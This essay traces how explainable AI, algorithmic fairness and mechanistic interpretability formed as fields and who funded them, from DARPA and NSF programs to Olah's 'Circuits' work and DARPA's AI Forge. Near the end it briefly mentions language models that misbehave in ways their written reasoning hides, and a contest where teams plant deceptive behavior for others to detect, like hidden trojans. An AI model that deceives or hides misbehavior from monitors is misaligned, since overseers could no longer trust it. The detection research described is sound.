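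The workshop grew into a conference in February 2018. According to ACM FAccT's announcement, the organizers expected more than 450 people in New York and had accepted 17 papers from computer science, law and other subjects. Barocas was the general chair. The MacArthur Foundation, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, Google, Facebook and the software company H2O.ai funded the conference, and the announcement names no federal agency. The conference took its present name, FAccT, after the 2020 meeting. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer and Cooper, 2022) describes it as the central venue for research on fairness, accountability and transparency.

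Dedicated federal money followed through a program on fairness in AI that the NSF ran with Amazon and opened to proposals in 2019. Each partner planned to provide about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Together that is almost $7 million a year, near the low end of what Gunning had expected to spend on teams building explainable systems. In 2022 the NSF announced 13 awards, including one for using explainable AI to make risk scores in juvenile courts fairer.

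The field already had a conference when this program began, so the program can't have founded it. But an NSF official told Nextgov that the agency had been funding fairness research "for some time", so some early researchers may have had federal grants.

### Olah's name for taking networks apart

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while at OpenAI. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to "Circuits", a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020 to April 2021. Olah has said he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, like those in Oregon State's tank experiment. Saliency was then the main way of interpreting image networks, and researchers increasingly doubted its reliability. Saphra and Wiegreffe include LIME in the same tradition.

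A language model that reads the sequence "A B A B A" will often predict "B". A saliency map might show that the earlier letters influenced this prediction, but not how the model used them. Researchers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic found pairs of components, called "induction heads", that together produce the prediction by locating an earlier "A" and picking out whatever came after it.

Such an explanation can be tested by interfering with those components, which should change the prediction in a particular way if the explanation is right. Some researchers want a stricter standard that requires an explanation to cover every step from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they don't explain how the model recognizes that the sequence repeats or how it turns the result into an answer.

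Until mid-2023, the people who took up this work shared most of their findings outside academic conferences, on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many had come from outside machine learning because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and thought that understanding models might help prevent it. Some opposed publishing, in case the findings helped others build dangerous systems. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, gave millions of dollars in grants.

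### Relabelling without DARPA

Natural language processing (NLP) researchers had been studying the insides of neural networks since at least 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and their main conference added a section on interpretability in 2020. When the mechanistic community turned from images to language in 2021, it took up many of the same questions, often without citing the earlier work. Several NLP researchers publicly complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods, and one wondered whether the label "mechanistic" mainly described an author's social network.

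Then many of the older group adopted the newcomers' label. Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation is partly a joke: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." By 2024, people used "mechanistic interpretability" to mean at least four things: finding the causes of a model's behavior, any study of a model's internals, work by members of a particular community, or all interpretability research. Researchers in the field were even using saliency methods again, though Olah had coined the term to exclude them.

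Saphra and Wiegreffe had both worked on the older kind of language interpretability, so they had reason to emphasize what the newcomers overlooked. But they also credit the newcomers with making the subject popular, and Olah has confirmed why he chose the name. The history they describe closely resembles the spread of "explainable AI" among people who were already working on interpretability. A new name can attract existing researchers when it comes with money, students and excitement, even if these don't come from a government agency.

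### DARPA's money got there anyway

Mechanistic interpretability is a less clear-cut comparison than it first appears, given the acknowledgements in some influential papers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues investigated where a language model stores facts. They scrambled the name of a person or thing in a prompt, then restored parts of the model's original internal activity to see which parts brought back the right answer. They could also change a single fact by editing one layer, but only in one direction. For example, changing how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" doesn't change how it completes a sentence that starts with the Space Needle.

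Three of the paper's researchers had a grant from the charity Open Philanthropy for AI alignment work, and two of them also had funding from DARPA's Explainable AI and SAIL-ON programs. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, credited the paper in a popular guide with "activation patching", which tests a component by swapping its internal activity between runs of a model. Two papers from 2020 had already used the technique. DARPA therefore helped fund the paper that made the technique better known, but not its invention.

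Federal support for David Bau, one of the two researchers with DARPA money, goes back at least to *Network Dissection* (2017). The NSF and a Defense Department fellowship helped fund that research, along with Google, Amazon, Toyota and others. Bau was the lead author of the paper, which measures how many units in an image network respond to something recognizable, such as an object or a texture. Tripling the number of units in one layer produced many more such units, with almost no change in accuracy. In 2024 Bau helped organize a series of workshops on mechanistic interpretability in New England.

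*Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of methods for looking inside image networks, also lists an award from the Explainable AI program. So DARPA was supporting this kind of research before Olah named it mechanistic interpretability. DARPA helped the field but did not found it. The researchers who named it and set its early direction worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the forums where it grew did not need DARPA contracts.

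### Where mechanistic interpretability stands

Two leading company teams have moved away from the goal that gave mechanistic interpretability its name. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

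Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models misbehaved in recent incidents. These are good reasons, but the change shows that a company can redirect its support for a field as quickly as DARPA can end a program.

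Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire is more optimistic about full reverse engineering. He disagrees with many researchers about why some units respond to unrelated things, such as one in an early image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks run short of units and pack unrelated ideas together, an arrangement they call superposition, and they began training a second model to separate the ideas. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence and that ordinary design flaws had made the old network confusing. He reports that with later improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer are easy to interpret.

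Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers spent years solving a problem that was mostly an accident of the models they studied. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

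One survey's reference list offers mild evidence that the split between the two interpretability communities is narrowing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites papers from both the main language conference and a mechanistic interpretability workshop, along with older work by language researchers.

### Three fields side by side

| | Explainable AI | Algorithmic fairness | Mechanistic interpretability |
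|---|---|---|---|
| Name | DARPA revived a term from 2004 | Workshop organizers grouped it with accountability and transparency in 2014 | Olah coined it, and Anthropic's articles spread it |
| Venues | Journals and conferences in many subjects | A workshop from 2014, then its own conference from 2018 | Online articles and forums, then workshops at academic conferences |
| Shared tests | None that most researchers use | Public datasets such as ProPublica's | No standard test, though a funder has planned a blinded contest |
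| Agreed results | Little agreement on terms or on what makes a good explanation | Proofs that common definitions of fairness conflict | Some working parts identified, but a founding idea is in dispute |

A founding program does not seem to have given explainable AI any advantage in the last two rows. Fairness has the firmest results of the three, and the French study of explainable AI's authors drew the same contrast. But some of this difference comes from the subjects. Fairness researchers could write their competing definitions as equations and prove that the definitions conflict, whereas nobody has an equation for a good explanation. The proofs didn't settle which definition a court should use.

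Shared tests don't require a government either. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, has announced a contest on detecting when language models reason or communicate deceptively. One set of teams will prepare the deceptive behavior, and others will look for it without knowing what it is. This resembles IARPA's trojan detection program, in which NIST hid trojans for other teams to find. Few charities have NIST's years of experience running such tests, so a charity may find it harder to keep one going.

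### What the comparison can prove

Fairness and mechanistic interpretability both formed without a founding DARPA program, so a research field doesn't need one. The Explainable AI program may still have helped its field form several years earlier or changed what researchers in it studied.

In both fields, other people and institutions also did the work of a program manager. In fairness research, Hardt and Barocas brought researchers together, ProPublica supplied a problem and data, and foundations paid for the conference. In mechanistic interpretability, companies and charities provided the money, and the forums gave researchers places to meet. Explainable AI could probably have found similar supporters, since hospitals and European regulators also wanted explanations. A charity or newspaper seems less likely to have arranged tests of learned components on an undersea vehicle, so the comparison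 is weakest for programs whose main customer is the military.

The three fields were also not independent of one another. Olah chose a name that distinguished his work from existing explanation methods, and the Explainable AI program was funding research on such methods at the time. Without that program, mechanistic interpretability might have had a different name, or its researchers might have had less reason to present it as new. The field is therefore a poor example of what would have happened without DARPA.

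The choice of cases introduces survivorship bias again, this time in favor of fields without programs, because both fields are well known and succeeded. A topic that faded for lack of funding would leave only a few forgotten papers. A better study would start with every workshop on AI reliability at the major conferences in, say, 2014 and 2015, record which topics later received a program, and follow them all for ten years. Even that would not be a controlled experiment, because DARPA tends to choose topics that already look promising.

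AI Forge may provide a different kind of evidence, because it is entering an established field. The idea came from a White House call for such a program in July 2025 rather than from a single program manager, and eight leading AI companies helped choose the research problems, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). DARPA is developing the program with the NSF to support university research on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) describes projects of up to a year, worth $750,000 to $3 million or more.

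The program received nearly 130 responses, and each university could submit only one, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page. This shows that universities want the money, but not that the program has changed what they study. In August 2026, the program's forum, described in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 institutions but no active projects.

DARPA now calls its aim "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that help particular users understand a model, anticipate its failures and oversee it. If researchers without AI Forge contracts begin to use that phrase in their papers, DARPA will again have influenced a field's vocabulary, though that alone would not show that the program had sped up the research.
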